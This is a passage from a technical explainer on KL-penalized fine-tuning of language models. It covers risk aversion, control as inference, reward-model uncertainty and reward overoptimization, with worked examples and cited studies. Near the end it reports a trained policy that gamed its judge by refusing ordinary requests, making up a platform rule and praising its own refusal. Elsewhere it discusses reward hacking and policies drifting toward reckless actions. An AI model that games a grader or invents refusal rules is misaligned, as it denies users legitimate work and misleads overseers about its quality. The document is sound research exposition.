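Cov_ref is the covariance under the reference policy, which is positive when responses with more of the trait tend to have larger multipliers.

In the example of clearing files from a server, the average multiplier at beta = 2 is 2.203, and the covariance between asking first and the multiplier is -0.388. Dividing the covariance by the average gives -0.176, which is the change in how often the model asks first, from 70% to 52.4%.

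The sign of the covariance determines whether training weakens, preserves or strengthens a trait. Two kinds of caution can therefore move in opposite directions under the same reward. Suppose the developer notices the lost files and changes the reward for deleting at once from 4 to -4, leaving 1 for asking and 2 for archiving. At beta = 2, the model avoids immediate deletion 99.6% of the time, up from 95% under the reference policy. But it asks for confirmation only 63% of the time, down from 70%, because archiving without asking still earns a higher reward.

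Cho, Song and colleagues (2025) state a version of this identity in *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff* as an upper bound on how far safety can drift during training with automatically checked rewards, and they give the exact ratio for E*[s] in one of their proofs. They assume that each response follows one of finitely many paths, each with a fixed chance of being correct and a fixed chance of being safe. If correctness and safety are statistically independent across the paths, the covariance is zero and the average safety doesn't change at any beta.

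Independence is a reasonable assumption for a mathematics problem, where hardly any of the possible answers are dangerous and the dangerous ones are no more likely to be correct. It fails badly for the gambles, because the reward is money and the trait is a willingness to accept less money on average in exchange for safety, so the reward depends directly on the trait. Cho and colleagues' result therefore offers some reassurance about refusals during mathematics training but very little about risk aversion during training on profit.

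They also give a worst-case bound for when independence fails. The change in safety is at most the square root of the chi-square divergence, another measure of distance between policies. This bound is loose. In the original file example at beta = 2, it allows a change of 58 percentage points when the actual change is 18. At beta = 1, it exceeds 100 points, so it doesn't rule out any change.

Whether training raises or lowers the share of cautious answers can also depend on beta. Suppose a reference gives cautious answers half the time and careless ones the other half. Cautious answers always get a reward of 0.6. One careless answer in ten is brilliant and gets 1, and the rest get 0.4, so careless answers average 0.46. At beta = 1, training raises the share of cautious answers slightly, to 53%. At beta = 0.1, it cuts the share to 15%, because the multiplier for a brilliant answer is now about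 55 times that for a cautious one. Training raises the share when beta is above about 0.21 and lowers it when beta is below that. A developer who saw caution survive a strong penalty could therefore lose most of it by lowering beta, even knowing that cautious answers get more reward on average.

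## Does the penalty itself make a policy risk-averse or risk-seeking?

The penalty makes a policy neither risk-averse nor risk-seeking, as long as it covers only the policy's own choices. Gambles are then valued at their average reward, and any caution in the tuned policy comes from the reference. A very similar calculation reweights whole histories, including chance outcomes that the policy doesn't control, and produces a strongly risk-seeking policy. Some training methods perform this second calculation even when their users want to penalize only the policy's own choices.

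### Averaging before or after the exponential

In the $40 choice, the sure option earns a reward of 0.4 and the coin flip earns either 1 or 0. The 12.5% chance of gambling at beta = 0.1 comes from averaging the coin flip's two possible rewards, which gives 0.5, and then exponentiating that average.

Suppose a developer instead records what happened each time the reference policy faced this choice, and multiplies each record's weight by exp(reward / beta).

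| History | Share under the reference | Multiplier | Share after reweighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes the $40 | 95% | 55 | 8.6% |
| Flips and wins | 2.5% | 22,026 | 91.4% |
| Flips and loses | 2.5% | 1 | 0.004% |

A policy that copies the choices in the reweighted records gambles 91% of the time. The coin flip now counts at its entropic value:

beta × log E[exp(reward / beta)]

This comes to about 0.93 instead of 0.5. The exponential function curves upward, so the entropic value is at least as high as the average, and it increases as the outcomes become more spread out.

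The extra value comes from treating the coin as if the policy could influence it. In the reweighted records, the coin wins 99.995% of the time. Turning a fair coin into a certain win adds log(2), or 0.69 nats, of divergence. At beta = 0.1 the penalty for this is only 0.069, which leaves 0.93 of the prize of 1. The real coin still loses half the time, so the policy that gambles 91% of the time earns an average reward of just 0.49. After the KL penalty, it scores 0.25 on the original objective, well below the unchanged reference's 0.405.

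Reweighting histories can also favor gambles that are bad on average. Suppose the coin flip is replaced with a 10% chance of $100, which is worth $10 on average, and the reference again gambles 5% of the time. Averaging first cuts the chance of gambling to 0.3%, while reweighting histories raises it to 68%.

### The error in control as inference

Researchers know this problem from control as inference, which treats choosing actions as a problem of probability. *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference* (Levine, 2018) reviews this approach, which adds an imaginary observation at each step, "this step was optimal," with a probability proportional to exp(reward). One then infers which actions the agent probably took, given that every step was optimal.

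Conditioning on optimality gives the usual exponentially reweighted policy when the environment is deterministic, but when outcomes are partly random, it also changes the agent's beliefs about how likely they are. Levine shows that the value of an action becomes its immediate reward plus log E[exp(value of the next state)], so one very good outcome can outweigh many bad ones. *Variational Inverse Control with Events* (2018) describes this as assuming that the next state will "conspire" to make good outcomes more likely.

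Levine's correction, in the same review, is to hold the probabilities of chance events at their true values and adjust only the policy. An action's value then becomes its immediate reward plus the average value of the next state, so the agent is risk-neutral about chance events. The 12.5% comes from this calculation.

Later work has kept the distinction. *Efficient Stochastic Optimal Control through Approximate Bayesian Input Inference* (2021) calls control as inference inherently risk-seeking, and notes that its own algorithm becomes more risk-seeking as it improves, because it weights costs more heavily as the average cost falls. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) repeats the warning that exact inference produces risk-seeking policies when outcomes are random.

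Ito and Kashima (2024), in *Risk-Sensitive Control as Inference with Rényi Divergence*, explain exactly what the uncorrected method optimizes. They replace the KL divergence between histories with the Rényi divergence, a family of measures that includes KL as a special case. This gives a separate setting for risk, eta. In the notation used here, a gamble's value is

-(beta / eta) × log E[exp(-eta × reward / beta)]

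Positive values of eta penalize spread and negative values reward it. As eta approaches zero, the formula approaches the average reward. As eta approaches -1, the best policy approaches the one that uncorrected inference produces.

| eta, at beta = 0.1 | Value of the coin flip | Chance of gambling |
|---|---|---|
| -1 (reweighted histories) | 0.93 | 91% |
| 0 (only choices penalized) | 0.50 | 12.5% |
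| 0.1 | 0.38 | 4.1% |
| 1 | 0.07 | 0.2% |

The penalty strength, beta, is the same in every row, so it doesn't determine the policy's attitude to risk by itself. *Equivalence Between Continuous-Time Risk-Sensitive Control and Rényi Divergence Minimization* (2026) extends the result to systems that change continuously and again finds that ordinary KL is the risk-neutral case.

Ito and Kashima also prove that if the world is deterministic, the same policy is best at every eta, even though that policy picks its actions at random. The policy's own randomness therefore doesn't count as risk here. When a language model writes an essay for a fixed grader, nothing outside the policy is random, so Korbak and colleagues' Bayesian reading of the penalty holds. The two calculations give different results once the reward depends on something like a market price, another person's reply or a noisy grader.

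### Which training methods reward luck

Reward-weighted regression samples responses from the reference, records their rewards, and trains the model to imitate each response with weight exp(reward / beta). If each weight uses the reward from a single attempt, the method averages the exponentials of the rewards, so with enough samples it produces the policy that gambles 91% of the time.

Filtering can have a similar effect. A developer may fine-tune the model only on attempts that scored above some cutoff. With a cutoff of $75 in the $40 example, every surviving attempt is a winning coin flip, so the model learns to always gamble. With a cutoff of $30, all the sure payoffs survive but only half the coin flips do, and the chance of gambling falls from 5% to 2.6%. Filtering therefore favors gambles when the cutoff is higher than the safe option's payoff.

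*You Can't Count on Luck* (Paster, McIlraith and Ba, 2022) tested a method closely related to filtering, in which a model learns to predict which action preceded a given total reward, and developers then prompt it with the reward they want. In one test, the training data contained a safe action and two gambles in equal numbers. The safe action always gave a reward of 1. One of the gambles also gave 1 half the time, but its average reward was -2.5.

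Among the attempts that earned exactly 1, two-thirds took the safe action and one-third took this gamble. A model that copies them earns -0.17 on average, and more data doesn't help. In the experiment, a Decision Transformer, a model of this type, earned -0.02 at best. A method that estimates the average value of each action earned the full 1.0.

Paster and colleagues fixed the problem by grouping attempts that differ only in luck and labeling each attempt with its group's average reward. Their method also earned 1.0, and it beat both alternatives on the number puzzle 2048 and on Connect Four against an unpredictable opponent. They point out that most standard tests for such methods involve little or no randomness, which hides the failure.

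A developer who uses reward-weighted regression can apply the same idea by replaying each choice several times and averaging the results before exponentiating. In the $40 example, averaging ten coin flips lowers the chance of gambling from 91% to 32%, and averaging 100 lowers it to 14%. Removing most of the bias can therefore take many replays when beta is small.

Policy-gradient methods such as PPO avoid the problem because they use the reward itself rather than its exponential. Over many samples, a gamble's wins and losses average out, so the policy moves according to the average reward. Levine shows that the corrected form of control as inference leads to the same update with one extra term for the policy's log-probabilities.

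GRPO is less straightforward because it divides each group's rewards by their standard deviation. *Uncalibrated Reasoning* (2025) trained models to predict the probability of yes-or-no events from observed outcomes. Models trained with GRPO became highly overconfident, while those trained with PPO or RLOO (which compares each response with the average of the others in its group) were well calibrated. The paper attributes the difference to the division by the standard deviation.

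That experiment tested forecasts rather than choices between gambles, but GRPO's formula suggests a bias there too. Suppose one response in a group flips the coin and all the others take the $40. A win beats the others by 0.6 and a loss trails them by 0.4, but dividing by the group's standard deviation makes both the same size. They cancel out on average, so training doesn't favor the coin flip despite its higher average payout. For the same reason, training on such groups would favor a gamble that pays $50 nine times in ten and otherwise loses $1,000, since it usually beats $40, even though it loses $55 on average. GRPO may therefore teach a model to accept rare disasters, an effect unrelated to the KL penalty.

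### Robustness to altered rewards

Some theoretical work seems to suggest instead that the penalty makes a policy cautious. In *Regularized Policies are Reward Robust*, Husain, Ciosek and Tomioka (2021) imagine an adversary who can change the reward but incurs a loss for moving it away from the original. They prove that the best policy under the penalty is also optimal for the worst reward this adversary would choose.

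Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues (2022), in *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary*, work out the limits on the adversary for a KL penalty. (Their beta is the inverse of the one used here, so the formulas below convert it.) If d(y) is the amount by which the adversary lowers the reward of response y, the adversary must satisfy

sum over y of pi_ref(y) × exp(d(y) / beta) ≤ 1

so it can't lower every reward at once. Against a given policy, its most damaging choice is

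d(y) = beta × log[pi(y) / pi_ref(y)]

The KL penalty lowers the reward for actions the new policy takes more often than the reference policy does, and raises the reward for those it takes less often.

In the $40 example with beta = 0.1, the adversary responds to the best policy by lowering the reward for gambling from 0.5 to 0.408 and raising the reward for the sure $40 from 0.4 to 0.408, so the policy earns the same from either option. It earns at least 0.408 on average under any change within the adversary's limits.

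This is useful protection against a reward that is slightly wrong, but it isn't risk aversion, because the calculation doesn't depend on the spread of outcomes. The adversary makes one change to the reward for flipping the coin and can't make the coin lose more often. If a sure $50 replaced the coin flip, the average reward would still be 0.5. The adversary's change would be the same, and a policy starting from the same reference probabilities would still choose that option 12.5% of the time.

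The protection can even encourage gambling. Suppose the reference flips the coin 95% of the time and the sure option pays $60. Training moves the policy toward the sure option, so the adversary lowers that option's reward. The best policy still gambles 87.5% of the time, although the gamble pays less on average than the sure option.

In another example from Brekelmans and colleagues, an agent moves around a grid, earning 5 for reaching a goal and losing 1 for stepping in water. Its reference policy is equally likely to move in any direction. Next to the goal, the adversary lowers the reward for moving toward it and raises the reward for moving toward the water. A policy that hedges against these changes sometimes moves toward the water, which most people would not call cautious.

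*Twice regularized MDPs and the equivalence between robustness and regularization* (2021) states the same restriction explicitly, proving that penalizing a policy is equivalent to preparing for uncertain rewards when the probabilities of each action's outcomes are known. Preparing for bad luck requires a different adversary, one that can change those probabilities.

### Pessimism about an uncertain reward

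Averaging first also ignores uncertainty about the reward itself. *Making Sense of Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Inference* (O'Donoghue, Osband and Ionescu, 2020) criticizes the approach in Levine's review for this. In its example, one action gives a reward of either 2 or -2 every time, and the agent doesn't know which. Trying the action once would reveal the answer, but the approach values it at zero, the average of the two, so an agent with many other actions worth about 1 will hardly ever try it.

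During fine-tuning, the uncertainty often lies in the reward model. In *Towards Reliable Alignment*, Banerjee and Gopalan (2024) trained ten reward models on the same data with the same settings, and the models gave widely different scores to the same answer about who created Superman.

Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, replace the single score with a probability distribution over possible rewards for each response. They then derive two ways to turn the distribution back into one effective reward:

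optimistic reward = beta × log E[exp(reward / beta)]

pessimistic reward = -beta × log E[exp(-reward / beta)]

The optimistic version treats the uncertain reward as evidence in control as inference, which raises the effective reward of responses of uncertain quality. The pessimistic version assumes an adversary that can change the probabilities of the possible rewards, with a penalty of beta per nat of divergence. If the reward distribution is Gaussian, the effective reward is the mean plus variance / (2 × beta) in the optimistic version and the mean minus variance / (2 × beta) in the pessimistic version.

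The pessimistic reward includes, as special cases, several existing rules for combining the scores of an ensemble, a set of reward models that score the same response. It approaches the average score when beta is very large and the lowest score when beta is very small. The Gaussian formula gives a third rule, the average minus a multiple of the variance.

Suppose eight of ten reward models score a response 1 and the other two score it 0. The last column below shows the variance estimated from these ten scores.

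| beta | Optimistic reward | Pessimistic reward | Gaussian formula (pessimistic) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| 1 | 0.86 | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| 0.1 | 0.98 | 0.16 | -0.09 |
| 0.01 | 0.998 | 0.02 | -8.1 |

At beta = 0.1, the Gaussian formula already gives a reward below the lowest score in the ensemble. Hahami and colleagues acknowledge this failure but still recommend the formula as the default for small ensembles, because the full shape of the distribution can't be estimated from a few models. Even the variance estimate has a typical error of about 71% for an ensemble of five. For distributions with extreme tails, they suggest CVaR, the average over the worst fraction of cases.

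Both formulas use the beta from the KL penalty, but Hahami and colleagues say that they do this only for simplicity. The beta that controls how far the policy moves from the reference can differ from the one that controls how pessimistic the effective reward is. If the two are the same, a developer who raises beta to keep more of the reference's caution also makes the effective reward less pessimistic. Separate settings avoid this but give the developer another number to choose.

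The paper is theoretical and includes no training experiments, so it doesn't show that its default would work better than existing rules. It cites experiments by Coste and colleagues in which pessimistic ensembles reduced reward hacking. It also cites work by Eisenstein and colleagues, who found that the models in an ensemble can share errors and that taking the lowest score can do worse than taking the average.

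Banerjee and Gopalan leave the reward alone and strengthen the penalty where their reward models disagree. In a simulation with 1,000 responses whose reward variances ranged from 3 to 100, this cut the standard deviation of the policy's return from 0.13 to 0.04 and barely changed the average. When the variances were all between 70 and 100, the standard deviation fell only from 0.14 to 0.12. They call the resulting policies risk-averse, but these policies avoid moving away from the reference based on unreliable scores. If the reference is reckless where the reward models disagree, the stronger penalty helps preserve that recklessness in the trained policy.

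Pessimism about the reward model is also different from risk aversion about money. If ten reward models all score the coin flip at 0.5, an ensemble's penalty for disagreement is zero, and the policy treats the flip like a sure $50. If their scores for the sure $40 differ, the penalty applies to the safe option instead.

The pessimistic formula produces risk aversion if a developer applies it to the possible winnings rather than to the reward models' scores. It then gives the certainty equivalent of a CARA agent whose alpha is 1/beta per unit of reward. In the $40 example, a pessimism setting (beta) of 1 makes alpha 0.01 per dollar, and the coin flip is worth $38, as it was to the original CARA agent. If the developer instead sets beta equal to a KL penalty of 0.1, alpha is ten times higher and the same coin flip is worth only $7.

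## Why does training on a flawed reward wear caution away despite the penalty?

Training makes high-reward responses more likely, including those whose reward is high by mistake. The largest mistakes probably involve risky responses, because a cautious reference policy rarely produces them and a reward model trained on its outputs has few examples to learn from. The KL penalty limits how far the policy moves toward these responses, but it is the same size whether the extra reward is real or an error.

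The calculations so far assume that the reward measures what developers want. In practice, developers train on a proxy reward, a measured score that can differ from what they want. Reward overoptimization means continuing to raise the proxy reward after true quality has stopped improving or begun to fall.

### How true quality rises and then falls

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, using a reward model in place of people because human judgments would have cost too much. They treated the scores of a 6-billion-parameter reward model as the true reward, which they called the gold reward. They used this model to label the better response in each pair, trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on those labels, and optimized GPT-3 policies against the proxies.

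As training went on, the proxy reward kept rising, while the gold reward rose, peaked and then fell. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, this curve fits the results of reinforcement learning:

gain in gold reward = d × (a - b × log d)

For best-of-n sampling, which draws n responses and keeps the one with the highest proxy reward, the true reward follows d × (a - b × d), where d is the square root of the KL divergence, a describes the early gains and b the later losses. For reinforcement learning, the formula is d × (a - b × log d), with its own values of a and b. Larger proxy models had a smaller b and nearly the same a in reinforcement learning, which delayed the decline. The reinforcement learning formula implies that the whole gain has disappeared by the time the KL divergence is about 7.4 times its value at the peak.

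Gao and colleagues ran most of their experiments without a KL penalty. When they added one at various strengths, the gold reward depended only on the policy's KL divergence from its starting point, so the penalty had the same effect as stopping training early. The penalty also widened the gap between the proxy and gold rewards at a given KL divergence. They warn that this result could be sensitive to the training settings.

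Later experiments found similar curves with other methods and newer models. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted the same formula to DPO and related methods, which have no separate reward model, using GPT-4's judgments as the measure of quality. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, used OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b as the gold judge and trained judges with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters to imitate it. When these judges scored responses without reasoning first, every policy trained on their scores eventually got poor scores from the gold judge. Larger judges delayed the decline but did not prevent it, and neither did adding a KL penalty.

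Developers can also collect new preferences during training and retrain the reward model. According to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), this slows overoptimization, but each round helps less than the one before. Gao and colleagues' formula similarly predicts that if training covers the same total distance in k rounds, the extra gold reward is proportional to log k, so going from two rounds to four adds only as much as going from one to two.

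How much divergence is safe depends on how much preference data the reward model learned from. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, prove that in a simplified model the average gain in true reward is at most

sigma_R × sqrt(2 × min[K, log(1 + 2pM)])

Further divergence from the reference policy risks overoptimization once the KL divergence passes roughly log(pM), where M is the number of comparisons and p is the share of all possible responses that suit a given prompt. Collecting 500 times as many comparisons therefore raises this threshold by only log 500, or about 6.2 nats.

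As M increased from 600 to 300,000 in their experiments, the highest gold reward grew roughly with the square root of log M, both for best-of-n sampling and for exponential reweighting of 8,192 responses per prompt. A plain logarithm fitted almost as well, so the exact shape of the curve is less certain than its slow growth.

None of these gold rewards measures caution, which can disappear long before general quality peaks. A divergence of 3 nats is enough to turn a policy that gambles 5% of the time into one that always gambles. If only one prompt in a hundred involves a gamble, that change adds 0.03 nats to the average over all prompts. A developer who keeps the average divergence low enough to protect general quality could easily miss the loss of caution.

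### Why errors favor risky responses

Gao and colleagues describe two ways in which a proxy reward fails. In the first, the proxy equals the true reward plus independent noise, so selecting for a high score partly selects for errors that happen to raise the score. If the true reward and the noise are normally distributed with equal variance, half of any gain in the proxy is, on average, a gain in the true reward. This noise makes optimization less efficient, but it can't make the true reward fall.

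The second failure occurs when training moves the policy away from the responses the reward model was trained on. For instance, a reward model may learn to favor longer answers because they were better in its training data, then keep rewarding length after added length stops improving the answers. Gao and colleagues think this failure causes most of the decline.

The first kind of error can wear caution away even without the second, if it is larger for risky responses than for safe ones. The argument below is derived from the formula for pi* and is not a published finding. Suppose a prompt has many risky responses, each with a fixed error in its measured reward. These errors are independent and Gaussian, with mean zero and standard deviation sigma, and safe responses have no error.

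Exponential reweighting multiplies the probability of each risky response by exp(true reward / beta) × exp(error / beta). For a Gaussian error, the second factor averages exp(sigma² / (2 × beta²)). The log-odds of the risky group over the safe group therefore increase by

difference in true reward / beta + sigma² / (2 × beta²)

The second term is a bonus for responses that are hard to score. With sigma at 0.1 and beta at 0.05, it equals 2. The table assumes that risky and safe responses have the same true reward and that the reference policy produces a risky one 5% of the time.

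| Penalty strength | Error bonus in log-odds (sigma = 0.1) | Chance of a risky response |
|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 0 | 5% |
| beta = 0.2 | 0.125 | 5.6% |
| beta = 0.1 | 0.5 | 8% |
| beta = 0.05 | 2 | 28% |
| beta = 0.025 | 8 | 99.4% |

Halving beta doubles the effect of a real difference in reward but quadruples the effect of errors in the measured reward. At beta = 0.05, the risky responses keep their original share even if their true reward is 0.1 lower than the safe responses'. The risky responses the policy favors have measured rewards that are 0.2 too high on average.

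In the $40 choice at beta = 0.05, the coin flip's higher average payout alone raises the chance of gambling from 5% to 28%. If the reward model also scores each wording of the decision to gamble with an error equivalent to $10, the chance rises to 74%.

The bonus arises only if the grader makes the same error each time it scores a given response, because the policy can then learn to favor responses whose errors raise their scores. If the error varied randomly each time, it would average out, as the luck of the coin flip does, and the bonus would disappear. There must also be enough risky responses. At beta = 0.05, most of the bonus comes from responses whose errors are about two standard deviations above average, so a few hundred equally likely responses are plenty. At beta = 0.025, it comes from errors about four standard deviations above average, which only one response in 30,000 exceeds,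 so many more responses are needed.

The derivation's most important assumption is that the reward model's errors are larger for risky responses. If scores for safe responses have errors too, the bonus depends on the difference between the two error variances and favors safe responses when theirs is larger. A reward model trained mostly on a cautious model's outputs will probably score risky responses less accurately, but one trained on outputs from a variety of models may not.

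*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves more generally that the gap between training on the proxy reward and training on the gold reward depends on 1/beta and the proxy's mean squared error, and that averaging several reward models narrows this gap. In the example, averaging four models with independent errors would cut the bonus from 2 to 0.5. The proof assumes that the models' errors cancel on average, so it doesn't cover a bias they all share. The pessimistic reward that Hahami and colleagues derive can offset the bonus, but only where the reward models disagree.

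### Rewards with heavy tails

Gaussian errors are rarely far from their average. Extreme values are much more common in a heavy-tailed distribution, where the probability of exceeding a level x shrinks more slowly than any decaying exponential function of x. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that the KL penalty can fail completely when the rewards of the reference policy's responses are heavy-tailed. Some policy then achieves an arbitrarily high average reward with an arbitrarily small KL divergence. Their proof covers tasks in which the reward depends only on the finished text.

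For example, suppose the reference gives a response with a reward above t with probability t^-2, for every t of at least 1. Its average reward is 2. Rewards between 1 million and 1.1 million have a total probability of about 1.7 in 10 trillion. A new policy moves 0.1% of its probability to these responses and otherwise behaves like the reference. This adds about 1,000 to its average reward, and the divergence is roughly

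0.001 × log(0.001 / 1.7 × 10^-13) - 0.001

or about 0.02 nats. Even at beta = 10,000, the penalty is only about 215, so the change is well worth making.

A policy can do better still by going further into the tail. Moving one billionth of its probability to rewards near one trillion also adds about 1,000 to its average reward, and the divergence is only about 0.00000004 nats. Every policy can be improved on, so no optimum exists. The formula for pi* also fails to give one, because it divides by Z, the reference's average of exp(reward / beta). The exponential grows faster than the probabilities shrink, so Z is infinite at every beta. The earlier calculations of how much caution survives assume a finite Z, so they don't apply here.

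A real language model has a limited number of possible responses, so Z is finite and an optimal policy exists. But if the largest rewards are extreme enough, that policy puts nearly all of its probability on the few most overrated responses.

Kwa and colleagues also prove that if true quality is not heavy-tailed, policies this close to the reference can hardly improve on its average quality. They call this outcome "catastrophic Goodhart", after the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. The danger to caution comes from the rare responses that change. The policy in the example acts like the reference 99.9% of the time, so a test of 300 responses would miss the difference about three times in four. If the overrated responses are irreversible actions, one in a thousand could still do great harm.

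They also looked for heavy tails in two actual reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. The scores mostly looked normally distributed, and therefore light-tailed, although one test of the larger model on random text was ambiguous. They then searched for text that the larger model would score far too highly. The best example scored only about 2.6 points above the average of Llama 2's ordinary responses, and Llama 2 was extremely unlikely to write it. A policy that used it 1% of the time would diverge from Llama 2 by 13.35 nats and gain less than 0.03 in average reward.

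That is good evidence against the worst case for these two models. It is weaker evidence about newer reward models or rewards from outside the network, such as trading profits, which Kwa and colleagues note are heavy-tailed. The theorem applies to trading profits only if the average rewards of the available responses are themselves heavy-tailed, which could happen if a market simulator has a bug that makes certain trades extremely profitable. Heavy-tailed market luck isn't enough, because the policy can't control it.

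### Collapse onto shortcuts the reference already allows

A policy can also get worse when the reward is accurate but training covers a limited set of problems. In *ARMOR*, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen math model with DAPO, a version of GRPO without a KL penalty. The reward for correct answers rose steadily in training, but accuracy on a separate set of competition problems eventually fell. They went back to the best checkpoint before the fall, made it the reference policy and resumed training at four KL penalty strengths.

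| Penalty strength | Accuracy on the separate problems |
|---|---|
| No penalty | Fell immediately |
| beta = 0.001, 0.01 or 0.1 | Improved briefly, then collapsed |
| beta = 1 | Stayed stable but stopped improving |

DeepSeek-R1, a well-known reasoning model, was trained at beta = 0.001, the weakest of these settings.

Huang and colleagues attribute the collapse to the small penalty for dropping some of the reference's habits. A model can abandon methods that work widely and settle on a few shortcuts that worked on the training problems, as long as the reference already used those shortcuts occasionally. Their measurements support this explanation, since raising beta sharply reduced the ordinary divergence, KL(pi, pi_ref), but reduced the swapped version, KL(pi_ref, pi), much less. The swapped version is large when the new policy drops habits.

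A flawed reward could outweigh the KL penalty and remove a cautious habit. Suppose the reference policy checks its work 80% of the time and skips the check the other 20%. A policy that always skips has a KL divergence from the reference of log 5, or about 1.6 nats. At beta = 0.1, the penalty is about 0.16, so always skipping scores higher than the reference if it raises the average reward by more than that.

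But this explanation is probably incomplete. The main runs used the K3 estimate in the loss, which *A Comedy of Estimators* found pulls the policy toward the reference as the divergence with the two policies swapped would. That should have helped preserve the reference's behavior, at least in contexts the new policy still reached. Huang and colleagues also ran the experiment with K2, half the squared log-ratio, which gives the correct gradient for the ordinary divergence. Accuracy collapsed in the same way, so the order of the two policies in the penalty can't be the only cause.

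One alternative drops the penalty and adds one correct response from the reference policy to each group of sampled responses. It also optimizes a mixture of the new policy and the reference. Accuracy on the competition problems rose from 37% to 43% over 200 more training steps, and a second model improved from 37% to 48%. Adding the reference's responses prevented the collapse, whereas training with the mixture alone still failed eventually.

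A developer could try to preserve caution in the same way, by mixing the reference's cautious responses into training. But the method adds only responses that earn full reward, and Huang and colleagues found that adding incorrect ones pushed the model away from the reference. If gambling earns more reward, cautious responses score lower, so the method would leave them out. The experiment measured only accuracy, so it provides no direct evidence about caution.

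### What limits the damage

Light-tailed errors do much less harm to true quality. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the errors are light-tailed and independent of true quality, and true quality has no upper limit, then average true quality rises without limit as the penalty weakens. Some of the optimization still selects for errors, but the rest improves true quality.

This result protects quality but not caution. Even with light-tailed, independent errors, the error bonus for risky responses raised their probability from 5% to 28%. True quality could keep improving within both the safe and risky groups while the policy shifted toward risky responses.

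Assuming that errors are independent of quality is also a strong assumption. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which true quality has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The measured reward has errors with a standard deviation of 2 for mediocre responses within 1 of the average, and no errors for the rest. Selecting for ever higher measured reward then brings average quality back to 0, because nearly all the highest scores belong to overrated mediocre responses. They suspect that a dependence between errors and quality explains why Gao and colleagues saw quality fall, even though reward models appear to be light-tailed.

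Bounded rewards rule out the heavy-tailed case and limit how far errors can move the log-odds. But if real outcomes can be extreme, clipping the reward at a limit introduces a new flaw. Kwa and colleagues point out that a trading agent with clipped rewards has no incentive to take huge gains or losses into account.

Suppose a gamble wins $100 nine times in ten and otherwise loses $10,000, so it loses $910 on average. If the developer clips rewards to between -$100 and $100, the gamble appears to earn $80 on average, twice as much as a sure $40. With 1 unit of reward per $100 and a KL penalty coefficient (beta) of 0.1, fine-tuning raises the chance of gambling from 5% to 74%. Clipping makes extreme reward errors harmless here, but it also hides the large losses that a cautious policy would avoid.

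Early stopping works about as well as the KL penalty in Gao and colleagues' experiments. But the developer can't rely on the proxy reward to decide when to stop, because it keeps rising after true quality has begun to fall. To protect caution, the developer needs a test of caution that isn't part of the training reward.

### When overoptimization produces refusals

A flawed reward can also make a model too cautious if it overrates refusals. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, policies trained with judges that reasoned before scoring received very high scores from the gold judge. One policy, based on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, achieved this by refusing ordinary requests. When a user asked for an essay of at least 350 words about habits that lead to success, the model replied that its platform's policy forbade such writing, then made up a rule to that effect and praised its own refusal.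 The researchers found this strategy in all of the more than 100 responses they inspected.

The gold judge kept giving the policy high scores even after the judge's instructions were rewritten to describe the trick. The policy also scored 89.6% on the creative writing part of the Arena-Hard benchmark, judged by GPT-4.1, compared with 85.2% for Gemini 2.5. The judges used in training scored overall quality, and harmlessness was only one part of that. The policy was trained without a KL penalty, so the result shows that overoptimization can produce refusals but not how much a penalty would have helped.

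The formula for pi* indicates roughly how strong the penalty must be when the reward measures only harmlessness. Suppose the reference refuses a harmless request 2% of the time, and the reward is 1 for a refusal and 0.8 for a helpful answer, because a helpful answer always carries some apparent risk. The optimal policy refuses 13% of the time at beta = 0.1 and 53% of the time at beta = 0.05.

A developer who measured caution only by counting refusals could miss that a model had become more willing to take risks when it did answer.

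## Can a policy stay close to a cautious model and still act recklessly?

A policy can stay close to a cautious reference model and still act recklessly, because the reference is usually a learned imitation of cautious people. An imitation gives some probability to actions those people would never take, especially in situations its training data didn't cover, and reward training can make those actions more likely. *RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) proves a strong version of this claim for an idealized imitator and reports a small experiment that partly supports it. The problem arises even if the reference predicts the people it imitates very well.

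### Close to the imitation, far from the people

Training a model to predict what cautious people write minimizes KL(people, imitation), which averages over what the people do. The penalty in fine-tuning limits KL(policy, imitation), which averages over what the new policy does. Neither limits KL(policy, people), the divergence that matters for safety.

Suppose the people never delete a user's backups, and the imitation deletes them 1% of the time. The divergence of the people from the imitation is log(1/0.99), or about 0.01 nats, so the imitation is very close to them by this measure. A policy that copies the imitation exactly has zero divergence from it but infinite divergence from the people, because it sometimes does something they never do. Cohen and colleagues point out that this is true however small the imitation's error is. A policy that always deletes the backups is only 4.6 nats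 from the imitation, and at beta = 0.05 the penalty is 0.23.

More data about the same situation helps slowly. An imitator that starts with a uniform prior over how often people take an action, and then sees them decline it n times, should, by Bayes' rule, assign it probability 1/(n + 2). After a million refusals, a policy that always takes the action has a KL divergence from the imitator of 13.8 nats. Each tenfold increase in data adds only 2.3 nats.

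Developers who copy caution from another model can reverse the direction of the divergence. Dhoot and colleagues trained each of their risk-averse models to match a copy of itself that had the character description in its prompt. They sampled responses from the model in training and penalized text that the prompted copy was unlikely to write. This corrects reckless actions that appear in the samples, but not those too rare to be sampled. The most risk-averse Gemma model also still diverged from its prompted copy by about 0.02 nats per token, or roughly 9 nats over an average response of about 400 tokens.

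### Why a lasting change can need little divergence

A model that imitates many people is uncertain about which kind of person it is currently imitating, so a lasting change in its behavior is much easier than you would expect from how rarely it makes reckless choices.

Suppose a conversation offers the choice between $40 and the coin flip several times, with a reward of 1 per $100 and beta = 0.1. Two reference policies each gamble 5% of the time. One makes each choice independently. The other plays one character for the whole conversation, and 5% of its characters always gamble. Exponentially reweighting the whole conversation gives these results, which were calculated for this example and are not published findings.

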